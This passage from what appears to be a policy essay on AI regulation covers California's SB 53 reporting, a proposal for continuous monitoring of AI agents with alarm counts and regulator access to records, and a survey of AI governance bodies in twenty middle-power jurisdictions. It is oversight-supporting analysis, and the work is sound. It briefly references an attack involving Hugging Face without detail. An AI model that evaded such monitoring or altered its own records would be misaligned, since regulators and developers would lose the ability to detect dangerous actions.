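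Victims and researchers can fill some of the gaps, because SB 53 also requires California's office to accept reports from the public. A company in Hugging Face's position could report an attack even if it did not know whose model was responsible. If the developer also reported the incident, the office could match the two reports. But the office is only required to review reports from developers.

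### Periodic reports and continuous monitoring

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that regulators who check AI only intermittently cannot oversee agents effectively or intervene when necessary. Its main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude seemed to do well at first, finding products employees wanted. By the end of the month, it had lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console.

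A report written after the first week, or after the second trial in Anthropic's offices, could have been accurate but still misleading, because an agent's mistakes can build up over many actions and a new setting can lead to different ones.

Periodic reports are also slow. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI first saw the problem seven weeks before the attack ended, and the attack lasted three days. A quarterly report could easily have arrived after the attack was over.

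Under continuous monitoring, a developer would record what its agents do and use software to flag dangerous actions. The regulator would see a running count of alarms, could examine the records behind a serious one, and could order the developer to stop the agents. The monitoring would have to include internal tests, because a system that covered only agents in public use would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

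Cost is the most practical objection, mainly because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 95 percent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would raise 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 210 people working eight hours a day. AI can do much of the sorting, as it did at Hugging Face, but somebody has to check that it doesn't discard real alarms. No regulator described so far could do this work itself, so the developer would have to do most of it and the regulator would check samples.

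Privacy is a harder problem for agents in public use. The records of an agent that manages somebody's email contain messages from people who never agreed to let a government read them. A government with live access to these records could use them for surveillance. A regulator could reduce this risk by receiving only counts unless it had a specific reason, or a court order, to see the contents.

Internal tests contain much less personal information, so the privacy objection is weaker there. Trade secrecy matters more, because records of an unreleased model's reasoning could show a rival how the developer trains and tests it.

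The records could stay with the developer if the regulator had a legal right to search them and check that they were complete. This would protect personal information and trade secrets better than a central government database, though it would leave the evidence with the company under investigation. The developer would also need to store the records where its agents could not alter them.

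## Twenty middle-power jurisdictions

A regulator can search a developer's records only if it has some leverage over the developer, and most countries have no frontier developer within their borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines what twenty governments outside the United States and China have done about general-purpose AI. More than half have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings.

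### How the researchers chose and coded the laws

The study covers three countries in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and three in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Peru). From Asia and the Middle East it includes India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The rest are the European Union, Germany, France, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Schwab and colleagues call all twenty middle powers because none is home to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has trained a model that large. The United Kingdom counts as a middle power even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because DeepMind belongs to an American company.

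The researchers chose the sample for its regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the results do not represent the rest of the world. In June and July 2026, five of them searched official gazettes, legal databases, and ministry and regulator websites for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who had to do what, how strongly it was worded, and whether the document was binding. An AI model proposed about 80 percent of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

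When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding, for a total of 382 provisions and 205 absences. This is good practice because a blank in an ordinary list of laws can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked.

### What documents leave out

Schwab and colleagues did not examine whether anyone follows the rules. They recorded each body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical skill, so a regulator with 200 engineers and one with no staff could look identical in their data.

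Documents can also make a country look weaker than it is. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The study also excludes defence and national security, so it would miss secret model testing by an intelligence agency.

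*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) describes a similar problem with the scores that development agencies use to rate national cybersecurity. Jordan has a data protection law, a cybersecurity strategy and credible institutions, but in the paper's example, a domestic worker in Amman doesn't know that the living room camera streams to someone's phone and couldn't name an authority to complain to. The scores come mainly from workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, which she is unlikely to attend.

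### 144 bodies, nine of them dedicated to AI

The study lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI. The other 113 are older institutions, such as ministries, bank supervisors and data protection authorities, and 29 of those deal with AI without formal instruction to do so.

Nine of the 144 bodies count as dedicated AI regulators. That count is generous, because five of the nine (the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes) have no enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

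The documents contain 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are in binding law:

- Two require developers to evaluate their own models. One is in the EU AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI Framework Act.
- One has the European Commission check certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market.
- One requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in Brazil's courts.
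- Two set up evaluation institutions without requiring anyone to evaluate anything.

The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings include a Korean law that does. Even counting Korea, most of the twenty governments have no legal power to make a developer test a model.

The non-binding provisions are also undemanding. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions specify a type of test but not what counts as failing it, so a company could comply by passing an easy test of its own design.

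Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body. All of these bodies except the EU's AI Office can only test and advise.

### Why testers and enforcers ended up apart

Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that governments built on existing institutions. A bank supervisor already has powers over banks, so a government that wants rules for AI in banking can ask the supervisor to write them. Few such regulators could test a frontier model, so governments set up new institutes to do this.

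Creating an institute is also quicker than giving it powers. A minister can set one up inside a department, as Britain did, but enforcement powers usually need legislation. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose binding evaluation duties, but none has passed. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. If a country like Nigeria passed its bill without hiring anyone who could check the evaluation results, it would have some of the strictest rules in the study but only nominal oversight.

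One good argument for keeping testing and enforcement apart is that companies are more candid with a body that cannot fine them. India has applied this argument to incident reporting. Its AI guidelines propose a national database where companies can report incidents without fear of a penalty, and a committee of its central bank recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to financial firms that report problems. India is the only jurisdiction in the study that leaves out penalties on purpose.

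Separation may also improve the science. If testers had to defend every result in court, they might prefer established tests to new ones that could reveal an unfamiliar danger. And institutes with similar roles may find it easier to work together. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy website, warns that differences in legal mandates can make it harder for institutes to share data.

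But these are arguments for having separate staff, and a government could accept them and still respond to serious findings. The law could require a named regulator to respond publicly within, say, 30 days when an institute reports a dangerous result. The institute could keep everything else it learned from the company confidential. Companies might become somewhat less open, but at present the developer alone usually decides what to do about a dangerous result. Schwab and colleagues point out that governments could link findings to a regulator's response without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

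### What Britain and Kenya can test

Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff and substantial computing power. It also gets early access to models with their safeguards off when companies and the White House allow it. It can therefore test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much the model helps a person do something dangerous.

Kenya had the lowest score in the sample on the researchers' index of national weight, which combines factors such as the economy, defence, computing infrastructure and diplomacy. It has a national AI strategy and a code of practice, but no binding law on general-purpose AI. A bill introduced in the Senate in February 2026 would create an AI commissioner and have a regulator accredit AI auditors. The government has yet to set up the incident-reporting channel it promised in the strategy.

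Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes but is not among the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the study. The two facts are compatible, because some members take part through another government office, and the researchers counted a body only if a law or policy document named it. They did not record how many engineers or how much computing power Kenya has. But it is possible to work out what a small team could do, using Stein and colleagues' range of 40 to 400 person-months per thorough evaluation:

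| | Britain's institute | A hypothetical Kenyan team of five |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per year | At least 1,200 person-months | 60 person-months |
| Thorough evaluations per year | 3 to 30 | One at most |
| Closed models before release | By agreement with the company | None without such an agreement |
| Closed models on sale | Some with safeguards off | The version that customers get |
| Open models | Full access to the weights | The same, if it can pay for the computing |

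The Kenyan team could download Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and run the same tests on an open model as the institute does. But the team could not find out what a closed model would do without its safeguards, or warn Kenyan banks about a model before its release.

A Kenyan team's one real advantage would be local knowledge. Its testers could judge whether a model's answer in Swahili was harmful or just badly phrased, and would recognize a scam aimed at people who use mobile money. A British team would first have to realize that these things needed testing, and then hire people who could do it.

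### What countries lose when they borrow results

A country that cannot test models itself can trust the developer's own results, rely on a foreign institute or use results that several countries have produced together. Even rich countries seek help from abroad. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a non-binding statement on AI that Norway and Britain signed on 12 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026), AI Norway, a hub within the country's digitalisation agency, will seek closer cooperation with the British institute on testing models and assessing their risks.

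This is much cheaper for Norway than building an institute of comparable quality. But Norway would depend on both Britain's access to models and its willingness to share results. If the White House again asked American companies to withhold models from the British institute, Norway would get no results either, and it would have even less influence over the decision than Britain.

A jurisdiction that relies on another's AI testing also gives up much of its say over what is tested. British testers will start with the dangers that worry the British government, and whoever designs a test decides what counts as passing. Iradukunda (2025), cited by Schwab and colleagues, warns that the better-resourced side in such partnerships sets the agenda and the methods. Treaty-making has a similar imbalance. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, the only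 binding international treaty on AI, and none of them was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that middle powers have little hope of constraining frontier developers and that, instead of trying to test frontier models, they should concentrate on how people in their own countries use AI. Most of the twenty already focus on domestic use, since their rules mainly cover public agencies, banks, online platforms and other users of AI. This makes sense for a biased loan program, because a Kenyan bank supervisor could order a bank to stop using it. It works less well for a model that helps criminals break into the bank, because the supervisor has no authority over the criminals and only the developer can change the model.

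### The international network and its joint tests

The main attempt to spread testing capacity is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine of them are among the study's twenty jurisdictions. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or South Asia.

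The network's first three joint exercises show how members divide the work:

- The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept".
- Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, published in February 2025. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that it explored whether test results change with the language of the test. Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
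- The same three countries led the third, published in July 2025, which tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or pose cybersecurity threats. Kenya again took part.

The language exercise is the best argument for the network, because no single institute has native speakers of every language in which people use these models. But joint testing does not spread technical skill evenly among members. Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Even Australia drew on outside researchers, including data specialists from its national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

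In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. The British institute also presented an engineering playbook. These shared tools save a new institute months of work, but they don't supply engineers, computing power or access to unreleased models. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests lending experts to countries with less capacity, and notes that a British-Canadian partnership has included sharing computing resources. Lending experts would probably help Kenya more than another guide, since somebody who has run evaluations in London can train colleagues in Nairobi. The risk is that an AI company then hires those colleagues.

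The shortage extends beyond the twenty jurisdictions. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference. They found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This assessment also relies on public information, so it does not make up for the lack of evidence about practice.

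### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

Finland and Norway want something more ambitious than a network. On 21 September 2026 their leaders published a joint call (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask for mandatory testing of models before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for countries in every region to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

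The Finnish page lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, as well as the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. The call remains open to others. Kenya, Singapore and South Africa signed. South Africa has no provisions in any of the study's four areas and withdrew its draft AI policy in April. The United States, China and Britain are not on the Finnish list.

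Without the United States and China, the institution would have no authority over most frontier developers and would have to ask them for access, as the British institute does. It might get more access than a single small country would, because the signatories include large markets such as Germany, Canada and Spain. The call does not specify who would pay for the institution, how many people it would employ or whether it could compel anyone to cooperate.

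Governments would also find it difficult to agree on the thresholds. South Korea's threshold for training compute is ten times the EU's, and a model must meet two other conditions as well. A model whose training compute falls between the two thresholds could face the EU's strictest rules and be exempt from Korea's. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, and none specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. Somebody would therefore have to develop and run tests to determine when governments should meet, and few of the countries that signed could do that today.

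Other options would not need a new institution. Japan's government already requires tests of the generative AI it buys, and new checks after a major update. If several countries set the same conditions, developers would have a commercial reason to meet them. Schwab and colleagues also suggest that countries keep their own records of serious incidents, using the categories in the EU's code of practice, and share them with the AI Office. Kenya could then report a harmful model to a regulator with the power to demand changes. But the AI Office has about 40 safety staff, and its first duty is to people in the EU.
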